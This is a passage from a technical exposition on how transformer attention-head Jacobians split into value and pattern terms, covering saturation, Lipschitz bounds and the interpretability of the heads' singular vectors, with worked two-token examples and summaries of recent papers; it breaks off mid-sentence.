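A shift that is the same for every source has no effect on the pattern either. Suppose we add a vector $\delta$ to every source and keep the query fixed. Each score $s_{ij}$ then increases by $c = r_i^\top \delta$, which doesn't depend on $j$. In the softmax, the extra factor cancels:

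$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} + c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im} + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = A_{ij}.$$

The attention weights don't change, however large the shift, and the output moves by $W_{OV}\,\delta$. The individual key parts need not be zero, but they cancel in the sum over sources, leaving only the value terms.

This argument holds only if the query stays fixed and the scores have no position-dependent rotations. In a language model, a token is normally one of its own sources, so adding $\delta$ to every vector in the context also changes the query, and the query part contributes too. With rotary position encoding, the key-reading direction depends on the distance between the two tokens, so we write it as $r_{ij}$. The scores then rise by $r_{ij}^\top \delta$, which differs between sources and so doesn't cancel. The ratio formula still holds with $r_{ik}$ in place of $r_i$.

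### The spread of the attended tokens

The query part, $W_{OV}\, C_i W_{QK}^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$, vanishes when the covariance $C_i$ does. This happens if one token takes all the attention, or if all the attended tokens have the same vector. The trace of $C_i$, which is the total variance of the attended vectors, shows how these two conditions combine:

$$\operatorname{tr} C_i = \tfrac12 \sum_{j,l} A_{ij} A_{il}\, \|x_j - x_l\|^2.$$

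Two sources drawn independently, with the attention weights as probabilities, are different tokens with probability $1 - \sum_j A_{ij}^2$. The total variance is half this probability times the average squared distance between the two tokens' vectors when the tokens differ. The probability depends only on the attention pattern, while the average squared distance depends on which vectors the head attends to and how it weights the pairs.

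The same probability is the trace of the softmax Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top$, whose diagonal entries are $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij}) = 1 - \sum_j A_{ij}^2.$$

It is zero if one token has all the attention and $1 - 1/n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. Averaging it over queries gives a measure of how much a head's pattern responds to changes in its scores, and we can compute it from the attention weights without taking derivatives.

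Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use it in this way. The trace equals $1 - e^{-H_2}$, where $H_2 = -\log \sum_j A_{ij}^2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how widely the attention is spread. They hypothesize that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so that further training would barely change them. A high trace while a model answers a question would then suggest that the answer depends on something the model hasn't learned well.

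A test of the first half of this used five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each checkpoint was run on 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers attached. For each pair of successive checkpoints, the questions were ranked by how much probability their correct answers had gained. The trace for the top tenth fell below that for the middle 80% at all four transitions. The pooled change was only $-0.0035$ on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was statistically very clear. The bottom tenth, whose correct answers had lost the most probability, behaved like the middle group.

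The trace, averaged over all heads, distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best competing method that also needed no training reached 0.685, although other methods did better on two of the five models.

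The spread of a head's attention fixes only the softmax's contribution to its gradient stability, although Ostmeier and colleagues write that it fixes gradient stability entirely. If a head spreads its attention evenly over identical tokens, its trace is close to one, but its pattern term is zero because $x_k - \bar{x}_i$ and $C_i$ are both zero. The link with correctness is empirical and could have other explanations. For example, harder questions might lead to more diffuse attention.

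The trace also makes a diffuse head look much more responsive than the spectral norm of the same matrix does. If 100 tokens share the attention equally, there are 99 independent ways to redistribute it, each with a gain of 0.01. The trace is the sum of these gains, 0.99, while the spectral norm is the largest of them, 0.01.

### What saturation removes

Saturation makes the softmax flat, but it does not simply remove the pattern term and leave the value term, as the two-token head from the previous section shows. We keep $x_1 = (1, 0)^\top$, $x_2 = (0, 1)^\top$ and $W_{OV} = I$, but change $W_{QK}$ from $\ln 3 \cdot I$ to $\ln 99 \cdot I$, again with the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ absorbed. Token 2 now places 1% of its attention on token 1 and 99% on itself. The attention-weighted mean is $(0.01,\ 0.99)^\top$, and the key-reading direction is $(0,\ 4.595)^\top$.

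For token 1, the deviation from the mean is $(0.99,\ -0.99)^\top$, with length 1.400. The key part has norm $0.01 \times 1.400 \times 4.595 = 0.064$, and the value term has norm $0.01 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.014$. For token 2, the deviation is only $(-0.01,\ 0.01)^\top$, but it is multiplied by a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.01.

| Frobenius norm | Token 1 (1% of the attention) | Token 2 (99% of the attention) |
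|---|---|---|
| Value term | 0.014 | 1.400 |
| Key part | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Key part ÷ value term | 4.5 | 0.046 |

There are only two sources and their key parts sum to zero, so the key parts have the same absolute size. The key part is under 5% of the value term for the token that gets almost all the attention, but 4.5 times the value term for the token that gets almost none.

With $W_{QK} = c\, I$, the ratio for token 1 is $c$ times the weight on token 2, and the ratio for token 2 is $c$ times the weight on token 1. At $c = \ln 3$, the ratio for token 1 was 0.82. As $c$ rises, the head sharpens, and the ratio for the ignored token (token 1) grows without limit, while the ratio for the attended token (token 2) eventually falls toward zero. The absolute size of the key parts first rises with $c$, because the scores react more strongly to a nudge. It peaks at about 0.32, when token 2 has about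 82% of the attention, and then falls because the flattening of the softmax outweighs the stronger reaction of the scores.

The ratio of the key part to the value term again depends on the norm and the dimension. With the vectors padded to 64 dimensions, the value term for token 1 has a Frobenius norm of 0.08, slightly more than the key part's, but the key part's spectral norm is still 6.4 times the value term's.

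Saturation therefore shrinks the pattern term, but for the ignored tokens it shrinks the value term even more. The usual claim is more accurate if we pool the blocks of a query. The squared Frobenius norms of the value terms in row $i$ add up to $\|W_{OV}\|_F^2 \sum_k A_{ik}^2$. As the trace of the softmax Jacobian goes to zero, this sum approaches its maximum, and nearly all of it comes from the one token that receives nearly all the attention. In the example, the pooled value terms have norm 1.400 and the pooled key parts 0.091. The query part, which belongs to the diagonal block, also has norm 0.091.

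A theorem by Castin and colleagues covers the limit in which all the token vectors are multiplied by a factor $R$ that goes to infinity, which multiplies every score by $R^2$. If each query has a unique highest-scoring source, the pattern term goes to zero and the Jacobian approaches the value term alone, with each query's weight on one token. Inputs with ties are exceptions, but they form a set of measure zero. For the lower-scoring sources, both terms go to zero, but the ratio grows like $R^2$ because both lengths in the numerator of the ratio formula grow in proportion to $R$.

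Castin and colleagues call this limit an oversimplified model, since real attention rows are sparse but usually have more than one sizeable weight.

During training, gradients travel backwards through the Jacobian of each layer. *Echo* argues that a single attention layer with low entropy, meaning concentrated attention, can restrict the gradient to all the layers before it because such a layer has a low effective rank. But low entropy in every row doesn't imply a low rank. If each token attends only to the one before it, and the first token attends to itself, every row has zero entropy. Over $n$ tokens, this attention pattern has rank $n - 1$, and gradients pass through the head's value term at nearly every position. The rank falls to 1 if all the queries attend only to the same token, but the residual stream still carries the gradient past the head.

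Saturation does shrink the gradients that train the query and key weights. Yudin and colleagues bound the derivatives of the head's output with respect to $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and each bound has as a factor the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian across all rows. If every row approaches a one-hot pattern while the weights and inputs stay bounded, these derivatives go to zero. Their bound for $W_V$ has no such factor, so a saturated head can keep learning what to copy when it has almost stopped learning where to attend. All of this concerns small changes, and a large change can still shift a saturated head's attention to other positions.

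### Why there is no global limit

The standard measure of how large the whole Jacobian can get is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ such that no change to the input ever changes the output by more than $K$ times as much. For a differentiable function, it is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. The spectral norm at one input is the local Lipschitz constant there.

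Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. Their proof sets the attending token's vector to zero. All its scores are then zero, so each of the $N$ sources gets a weight of $1/N$, and the value term is $W_{OV}/N$. The key-reading direction is also zero, which removes the key part. The query part remains, and it contains the covariance of the sources, which grows without bound as the other tokens move apart.

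In one dimension with all the weights equal to one, suppose the attending token is at 0 and two others are at $L$ and $-L$. The value term is $1/3$ for any $L$. The query part is the variance, $2L^2/3$, which is about 67 for $L = 10$ and about 6,667 for $L = 100$. It is large when $L$ is large because a tiny change in the attending token is then enough to shift its attention towards one of the two distant tokens.

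Adding biases doesn't help. Kim and colleagues show that if $W_Q$ has full rank, one can instead choose an $x_i$ that $W_Q$ maps to the negative of the query bias, which makes the query zero. Even without biases, $x_i$ doesn't have to be zero when $d_h$ is smaller than $d$, because $W_Q$ then maps many nonzero vectors to a zero query.

The proof relies on the query part, but the key part can also grow without limit. Take $x_i = (L, 0)^\top$, with two other sources at $(L, L)^\top$ and $(L, -L)^\top$, and let $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}/\sqrt{d_h}$ be the identity. All three scores are $L^2$, so the weights are equal and the mean is $(L, 0)^\top$. The key part for either of the other sources then has norm $L^2/3$, while the value term's norm stays at 0.47. This growth requires sources that are far apart but receive equal attention, and a long key-reading direction.

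Kim and colleagues propose scoring a pair by minus the squared distance between query and key, instead of by their dot product, and computing queries and keys with the same weight matrix. Each token's query then equals its own key, so the distance between them is zero, and the weight of a distant token falls exponentially. This more than offsets the distant token's larger contribution to the variance. In suitably scaled coordinates, the total variance of the attended tokens is at most $\log N$ for a sequence of $N \geq 3$ tokens, and the operation has a finite Lipschitz constant for each sequence length. If queries and keys use separate matrices, distant tokens can still share the attention equally, and the Jacobian can again grow without limit.

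One experiment compared the two kinds of attention in small character-level language models with a fixed learning rate. The models with dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with the alternative trained stably up to 18, the deepest that fit on one GPU. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the covariance is the cause, because the alternative also changes the values and ties two weight matrices together.

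Normalisation keeps a real head's inputs bounded. A function with continuous derivatives has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the head as defined here, which takes normalised vectors as input. But as Kim and colleagues stress, we can't infer the constant's size from the fact that it is finite.

### Growth with sequence length

Castin and colleagues put a number on it. They consider a single head without an output matrix and assume that no token vector is longer than $R$. Then no score can exceed $m = \|W_{QK}\|_2 R^2 / \sqrt{d_h}$ in absolute value. For the masked attention of language models, their bound on the Lipschitz constant over $n$ tokens becomes

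$$\sqrt{3}\; \|W_V\|_2\, \sqrt{m^2 (n + 1) + n}.$$

The proof bounds the three parts of the Jacobian separately. Under the square root, the value term contributes $n$, the key part contributes $m^2 n$, and the query part contributes $m^2$. For large $n$, the bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$ because of the value term and the key part.

The value term can be large because many queries can attend to the same token. If all $n$ queries give token 1 their full attention, a nudge of length $\varepsilon$ to token 1 changes each of the $n$ outputs by $W_V$ times that nudge. The combined length of these changes is up to $\sqrt{n}\, \|W_V\|_2\, \varepsilon$. The attention pattern does not change here, so a large Jacobian does not by itself imply a large pattern term. A nudge to one token's query, however, affects only that token's output.

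Castin and colleagues also show that the growth rate is attainable. With $W_V = I$ and $n$ not astronomically large, the local Lipschitz constant of unmasked attention is at least $\sqrt{n - 1}/2$ for some inputs that put one token at one point and all the others at a second point. If all $n$ tokens are identical, the local constant is exactly 1 for any $n$, because the pattern term is zero and each output is the plain average of the sources.

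A sharper version of the bound uses the same quantities as the ratio formula. Suppose that no two tokens are more than $\Delta$ apart and that no key-reading direction is longer than $\rho$. The bound is then

$$\sqrt{3}\; \|W_V\|_2\, \sqrt{(\rho^2 \Delta^2 + 1)\, n + \rho^2 \Delta^2}.$$

The 1 comes from the value term, and the product $\rho\Delta$ limits how far the key part can exceed it. The theorem as stated is missing the condition that $\rho$ also limits the lengths of the vectors $W_{QK}\, x_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. The query part depends on these vectors, which can be long even if every key-reading direction is zero.

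Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of whole attention layers, each with 12 heads, in BERT and GPT-2. BERT normally reads text in both directions, but they also ran it with a mask. The inputs were passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew like $\sqrt{n}$, the worst-case rate. The vectors in these inputs were about as long as those from real text for the BERT models, but had to be almost four times as long for the random GPT-2.

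In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. Castin and colleagues trace this to its learned position encoding, which makes the average length of the normalised vectors depend on the length of the text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$. The experiment with this model mixes the effect of text length with the effect of changing vector lengths, and one can't extrapolate a growth rate from it to models with other position encodings, or from 100 tokens to the much longer contexts of current models.

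### A bound that uses the attention pattern

The bounds so far depend on the weights and on the lengths of the vectors, and they assume the worst about the attention pattern. Yudin and colleagues bring the pattern in. With $X$ for the matrix that has the token vectors as its rows, $A$ for the attention pattern, and $a_i$ for its row $i$ written as a column, their bound on the local constant of one head is

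$$\|W_V\|_2 \left( \|A\|_2 + 2\, \|X\|_2^2\, \frac{\|W_{QK}\|_2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, \max_i \big\| \mathrm{diag}(a_i) - a_i a_i^\top \big\|_2 \right).$$

The first piece, $\|W_V\|_2 \|A\|_2$, is exactly the spectral norm of the value term over all positions. The second piece is an upper bound on the pattern term and contains the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian.

Yudin and colleagues also found a simple estimate of that norm. If the largest weight in a row is $p$ and the second largest is $q$, the norm lies between $q$ and $p(1 - p + q)$. The upper bound is at most $1/2$, which it reaches when two tokens each have half the attention. It is small when one token has nearly all the attention or when many tokens share it evenly. For the two-token head, the upper bound equals the norm, which is 0.375 with weights of 25% and 75%, and 0.0198 with weights of 1% and 99%. In a large vision transformer,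 which treats patches of an image as tokens, the estimate was off by 3.5% on average.

In the same model, with 196 tokens per image, their bound on the whole Jacobian was tighter than the earlier ones. It isn't always tighter, because the factor $\|X\|_2^2$ can grow in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, faster than $\sqrt{n}$. The bound also takes a maximum over rows, so one query with evenly split attention determines the bound for the entire head, even if all the other queries are saturated.

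The paper's conclusion that sufficiently concentrated attention has a stabilising effect is right for the pattern term of the bound, but concentration can increase the value term. For example, $\|A\|_2$ rises from 1 when all 196 tokens spread their attention evenly to $\sqrt{196} = 14$ when they all attend to the same token. Concentration lowers the overall sensitivity only if it reduces the pattern term by more than it increases the value term.

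An experiment suggests that the softmax factor matters in practice. Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer with a penalty on their estimate of the softmax Jacobian's norm, which pushes each row towards either even or one-hot attention. The penalty considerably reduced the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy under one type of adversarial attack, which alters the pixels slightly to cause errors, rose from 13.1% to 18.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The penalty acts throughout training and can also change the weights, so we can't tell from this result how much of the original sensitivity came from the pattern term.

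The bounds also don't show which term is larger on typical inputs. In the pretrained models that Castin and colleagues examined, a lower bound on the largest possible score $m$ was on the order of 100 to 1,000. With $m = 100$, the value term accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the sum under the root in their bound, so the pattern term dominates the bound. This result depends on assuming that the attended tokens are as far apart as their lengths allow, that the attention is split between them, and that every matrix acts on its most sensitive direction. Even with $m = 100$, a saturated head can have almost no pattern term.

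Upper bounds also add the sizes of the parts as if they always reinforced each other. In the original two-token head, however, the key part cancelled most of the value term in one entry of the block. The spectral norm describes only the single most effective perturbation, so it gives little information about how a token's vector changes from one piece of text to another. Comparing the two terms on ordinary text requires computing each term separately on that text, for each head.

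## How do the two terms relate to the singular vectors of the head's weight matrices?

The value term always has the same singular vectors as $W_{OV}$, whatever the text. The pattern term mixes the singular vectors of $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ in proportions that depend on the tokens, so the weights alone don't determine which directions it reads or writes. We can see this by writing both matrices in singular form:

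$$W_{OV} = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top, \qquad W_{QK} = \sum_m \lambda_m\, y_m z_m^\top.$$

Each sum has at most $d_h$ nonzero terms. $W_{OV}$ reads $v_m$ in the attended token and writes $u_m$. $W_{QK}$ reads $y_m$ in the attending token and $z_m$ in the attended token.

### What each part reads and writes

The value term is $A_{ik} \sum_m \sigma_m u_m v_m^\top$. The attention weight $A_{ik}$ scales every singular value $\sigma_m$ equally, so it does not change the singular vectors or their order.

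For the key part, we substitute the singular form of $W_{QK}$ into the key-reading direction:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_m \lambda_m\,(y_m^\top x_i)\, z_m.$$

So $r_i$ is a combination of the vectors $z_m$, each weighted by its singular value times the attending token's component along the partner vector $y_m$. A $z_m$ with a large singular value contributes nothing if the attending token has no component along $y_m$, and one with a small singular value can dominate if that component is large. The key part reads only along $r_i$, which is the same for all the sources of query $i$, and writes along $W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)$, which differs by source.

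The query part contains both matrices in full:

$$\frac{W_{OV}\, C_i W_{QK}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{m,l} \sigma_m \lambda_l\,(v_m^\top C_i z_l)\; u_m y_l^\top.$$

The number $v_m^\top C_i z_l$ is the attention-weighted covariance between the sources' components along $v_m$ and along $z_l$. A nudge to the attending token along $y_l$ moves attention towards sources with a large component along $z_l$. This changes the output along $u_m$ only if those sources also differ from the average along $v_m$. If the two components are uncorrelated across the attended tokens, the nudge doesn't change the output along $u_m$, however large $\sigma_m$ and $\lambda_l$ are.

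| Part | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Value term | each $v_m$, with gain $A_{ik}\sigma_m$ | the matching $u_m$ |
| Key part | $r_i$, a combination of the $z_m$ | $W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)$, a combination of the $u_m$ |
| Query part | combinations of the $y_m$ | combinations of the $u_m$ |

All three parts therefore write into the same space of at most $d_h$ dimensions, but they read from three different ones.

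For a source token ($k < i$), we can also write the whole block as a single product:

$$J_{ik} = A_{ik} W_{OV}\big(I + (x_k - \bar{x}_i)\, r_i^\top\big).$$

To first order, a nudge $\delta$ thus has the same effect as the nudge $\delta + (r_i^\top \delta)(x_k - \bar{x}_i)$ would have if the attention pattern were held fixed. If $\delta$ raises the token's score, the added part moves the token's vector further from the mean $\bar{x}_i$, which changes the output in the same way as the extra attention does.

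The product also limits how much the key part can change the value term's spectrum. With $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$, a $W_{OV}$ of full rank 64 has a 704-dimensional null space. For nearly all inputs, the block's null space also has 704 dimensions, and the two spaces share at least 703 of them. Adding a rank-one matrix can lift at most one singular value above the previous maximum, so at most one singular value of the block can exceed $A_{ik}\sigma_1$. These limits apply to the block for a single query. Each later query has its own $r_i$, so a small change to one token can affect the attention patterns of different queries through different directions.

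### A direction that $W_{OV}$ reads weakly

We return to the two-token head with $x_1 = (1, 0)^\top$, $x_2 = (0, 1)^\top$ and $W_{QK} = \ln 3 \cdot I$, but replace $W_{OV} = I$ with

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors of $W_{OV}$ are the two axes, with singular values 2 and 0.5 respectively. The attention weights don't depend on $W_{OV}$, so token 2's weights are still $1/4$ on token 1 and $3/4$ on itself, with $\bar{x}_2 = (1/4,\ 3/4)^\top$ and $r_2 = (0,\ 1.099)^\top$ as before.

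For a nudge to token 1, the value term is $\tfrac14 W_{OV}$. The key part is

$$\tfrac14\, W_{OV}(x_1 - \bar{x}_2)\, r_2^\top = \tfrac14 \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ -0.375 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.099 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.412 \\ 0 & -0.103 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the block is

$$J_{21} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.125 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.412 \\ 0 & -0.103 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.412 \\ 0 & 0.022 \end{pmatrix}.$$

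For a nudge to token 1 along $(0, 1)$, the direction that $W_{OV}$ reads most weakly, the value term contributes 0.125 per unit of nudge along the second axis. The pattern term contributes $(0.412,\ -0.103)$ per unit, which has norm 0.425 and lies mostly along the first axis. The nudge makes token 1 more similar to the query, so the head attends to token 1 more and copies more of its existing content, which $W_{OV}$ reads strongly.

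The head's full responses to nudges along the first and second axes have norms 0.5 and 0.413, although the first singular value of $W_{OV}$ is four times the second. Even if we lowered the second singular value from 0.5 to zero, a nudge along the second axis would still move the output by 0.412 along the first. We therefore can't use the singular values of $W_{OV}$ alone to determine which inputs don't affect the head's output.

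The block has its own singular vectors. Its top gain is 0.648, and its top reading direction lies about 40 degrees from the first axis, while its top writing direction turns by only about one degree. Its lowest gain is 0.017, for a nudge along $(0.64,\ -0.77)$. The value term and the key part almost cancel there, because the nudge adds to the content that the head copies from token 1 but also lowers the attention on that token.

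### Do the singular vectors mean anything in trained models?

Every matrix, even a random one, has a singular value decomposition, so the existence of the decomposition is no reason to expect a single $v_m$ or $z_m$ to correspond to something a person would recognise. Most of the evidence that they do concerns $W_{QK}$. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split the attention scores of the heads in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads each) into their 64 terms $\lambda_m\,(y_m^\top x_i)(z_m^\top x_j)$, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. They ran the model on 256 prompts such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Researchers often use this task, called indirect object identification, because earlier work found many of the heads involved.

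Whenever a head gave more than half its attention to one source, Franco and Crovella set aside as noise the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. The remaining terms were all positive, and there were usually 20 or fewer, often only two or three. Head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4), which attends to the previous token, mainly used a single direction. Head 8.6 used about the same six directions across prompts. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used many directions, as expected of a head that has to compare whole vectors. The number of remaining terms was also small on 256 excerpts of ordinary text.

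However, a small count under this rule isn't strong evidence of sparsity. Suppose the 64 terms were independent draws from a standard normal distribution and happened to sum to 8, one standard deviation above zero. The largest four or five would usually be enough to reach the total, even though the terms aren't sparse.

The interventions are more informative. Franco and Crovella took the part of an earlier head's output that lay along a later head's selected directions and subtracted it from the residual stream. For almost all the connections they tested, this lowered the model's preference for the right name, and adding the same part a second time raised it. When they changed only the later head's input, the input vectors before and after the change generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a very small change along these directions was enough to affect the answer.

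Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why such directions should be meaningful. They trained a toy model whose token vectors are sums of known feature vectors, together with a head that had to attend when the query token contained one feature and the source token contained a particular other feature. After training, the leading left singular vector of $W_{QK}$ pointed along the first feature and the leading right singular vector along the second. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, every pair lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values were larger for more important pairs.

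In their theorem for the case of one pair, the singular vector is the feature multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The two point the same way if the features are spread evenly over all directions, or if the feature is perpendicular to all the others, but not in general. Features in real models aren't spread evenly. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as those of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, far above chance. A cosine of 0.75 is still an angle of 41 degrees.

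Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the authors tested a consequence of the idea that features line up with singular vectors. If they do, a few terms should account for the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other sources. This difference is better to decompose than the score itself because it excludes anything that raises all the scores equally, which has no effect on attention. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training checkpoints, the decomposition became sparser during training in the heads known to take part in the name task. When the authors randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared, so it can't be a by-product of a few large singular values. Some heads showed much weaker sparsity than others.

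The largest terms in Pythia often belonged to the smallest singular values. This can happen because each term in the formula for $r_i$ depends as much on the attending token's component along $y_m$ as on $\lambda_m$.

Even so, a sparse score doesn't imply a sparse key-reading direction. Each term of the score is the coefficient of $z_m$ in $r_i$ times the source's component along $z_m$, up to the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$. The direction $r_i$ can have large coefficients on many vectors $z_m$ along which the current sources have almost no component. Those coefficients contribute almost nothing to the score, but they belong to the key part because a nudge could move a source along any of those vectors.

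### Several functions in one head

If single directions carry meaning, one head can do several jobs. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) describes three for head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, which earlier work had labelled a "name mover" because it copies the right name in the same task. The head's first singular direction responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to later ones. The seventh separates names from actions, with an average activation of 3.52 for names and $-4.44$ for words like "went" and "gave". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention than at the second.

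To find the important directions, Ahmad and colleagues learned a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every singular direction of every head and every feed-forward layer. They trained the mask to be mostly zero while leaving the model's predictions unchanged. On the name task, about 9% of the directions were enough for an exact-match score of 0.77, with accuracy falling from 0.79 to 0.70. On a pronoun task, about 3% gave an exact-match score of 0.86. They also describe the loss on a third task, comparing numbers, as minimal, but the exact-match score was only 0.33. The learned mask preserved the model's predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values.

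For $W_{OV}$ and the feed-forward layers, the method replaces, rather than deletes, the activation along a masked direction, using the activation from a slightly altered prompt that calls for a different answer. So the 9% are roughly the directions that have to carry the difference between the two prompts, and the model may need many of the others to produce sensible text at all. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal argument for why singular directions should be the right units, and they tested only GPT-2 small.

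Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, look at both matrices together. In their account, a source token writes strongly to another token only if the two match along a pair $(y_m, z_m)$ and the source also has a large component along some $v_m$. They had a language model write a short description of what activates each of the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, and tested how well each description predicted which texts activate the vector.

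In one layer 11 head, the second pair of singular vectors connects words about festivals on the query side with months, holidays and seasonal events on the source side. The top $v_m$ of the same head responds to references to Christmas and related holidays. In a text that mentions Halloween and later a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Setting the second pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention.

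The descriptions are weaker evidence. Those for this head scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.143, but those for many other singular vectors scored zero. Cho and colleagues also point out that the same automatic procedure produces plausible descriptions of random directions. They regard the ablation as better support, but it tests only the pair in $W_{QK}$, so it leaves open whether the $v_m$ of $W_{OV}$ have the meanings the descriptions give them.

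*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also treats the singular vectors of each head's $W_{OV}$ as the directions that the head reads and writes, in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The paper represents vectors as rows, so its left singular vectors are the reading directions and its right singular vectors are the writing directions, which is the reverse of the convention here.

### Singular values ignore the data

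The singular values of a weight matrix give the response to a unit-length nudge in each direction, whether or not the vectors of real text vary in that direction. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured how much this matters for the scores. For each head of five language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, he compared the spectrum of $W_{QK}$ with that of the table of scores between all pairs of tokens in a 256-token passage, after subtracting each query's average score. The passages came from five books, including works by Dickens, Darwin and Shakespeare.

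The median number of components per head needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values was 38 to 75 for $W_{QK}$, depending on the model, but only 2 to 11 for the scores. (The abstract gives the number of heads as 5,888, but the paper's counts for the five models add up to 2,928.) In GPT-2, a single component accounted for 72% of the variation in the scores and only 5% of that in $W_{QK}$. Some of this concentration may come from the first token of the text, which many heads attend to heavily when nothing is more relevant.

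The gap shows that the tokens in any one passage use only a small part of the directions $W_{QK}$ responds to. Lee concludes that no fixed projection of the queries and keys can exploit this, because the relevant directions change with the context. But a nearly flat spectrum of the weights doesn't prove that the directions change, since the inputs could use the same few directions in every text.

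Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *SVD-Attention*. They run a model on a small sample of texts and measure how much the tokens vary along each $y_m$ and each $z_m$. They then rank the pairs by the singular value times the geometric mean of the two variances and permanently delete the lowest-ranked pairs. In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned here to find answers in a passage, this reduced the average number of pairs per head from 64 to 29. On a standard test, the model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 83.01 to 82.85. But across their question-answering experiments, applying the same rule to other layers lowered scores by up to 50 points.

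Sanyal and colleagues also tested ranking the pairs by singular value alone, without the variances. They deleted pairs in the middle four layers of RoBERTa-base, where the model is sensitive to deletions, and tested it on questions about news articles. The score fell from 70.81 to 59.77 when the ranking included the variances, and to 20.73 when it used only the singular value, even though the singular-value ranking kept about ten more pairs per head. In a vision transformer, the two rankings differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. So the singular value alone is a poor guide to which directions a head uses in some models, but works almost as well as the ranking with variances in others.

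Their explanation is that a pair has no effect if all the sources have the same component along $z_m$, because it then adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels it. But a pair does have an effect if the attending tokens all have the same nonzero component $c$ along $y_m$ and the sources differ along $z_m$. It then adds $\lambda_m c\,(z_m^\top x_j)/\sqrt{d_h}$ to the score of source $j$, which favours the same sources for every query, and the softmax doesn't cancel it. Their formula wrongly gives this pair zero importance. A head in which every token attends to the first one could depend on such a pair.

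### Where the covariance turns the singular vectors

The argument about constant components applies only to the query part of the Jacobian. If all the attended sources have the same component along $z_l$, then $C_i z_l = 0$, and the term with $\lambda_l$ drops out of the query part. The term remains in the key part because $r_i$ still contains $z_l$. Slightly changing one source along $z_l$ makes it differ from the others and changes its score.

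We can add such a direction to the two-token head by giving both tokens a third coordinate equal to 1. $W_{QK}$ has a gain of 10 along this coordinate, and $W_{OV}$ maps it to zero. Both scores of token 2 rise by 10, so the attention pattern and the output stay the same, and the query part of token 2 doesn't respond to the new direction. But the key-reading direction grows from $(0,\ 1.099)^\top$ to $(0,\ 1.099,\ 10)^\top$, and the norm of the key part for token 1 grows from 0.425 to 3.89. The new direction accounts for nearly all of the key part, even though deleting it from the head would not change the attention pattern or output on this text. Whether such a key part matters depends on whether the perturbations of interest move a token along that direction.

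The covariance also makes the query part's singular vectors differ from those of the weights. The query part would have the $y_l$ and $u_m$ as its singular vectors if $v_m^\top C_i z_l$ were nonzero for at most one $m$ for each $l$, and at most one $l$ for each $m$. The architecture does not ensure this. Even if the attended tokens varied equally in all directions, so that $C_i$ was a multiple of the identity, these numbers would be proportional to the overlaps $v_m^\top z_l$ between the reading directions of two separate matrices, which need not meet the condition.

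The original two-token head with $W_{OV} = \mathrm{diag}(2,\ 0.5)$ shows how strong this effect can be. Its $W_{QK}$ is a multiple of the identity, so it has the same gain in every direction and prefers none. The query part of $J_{22}$ is

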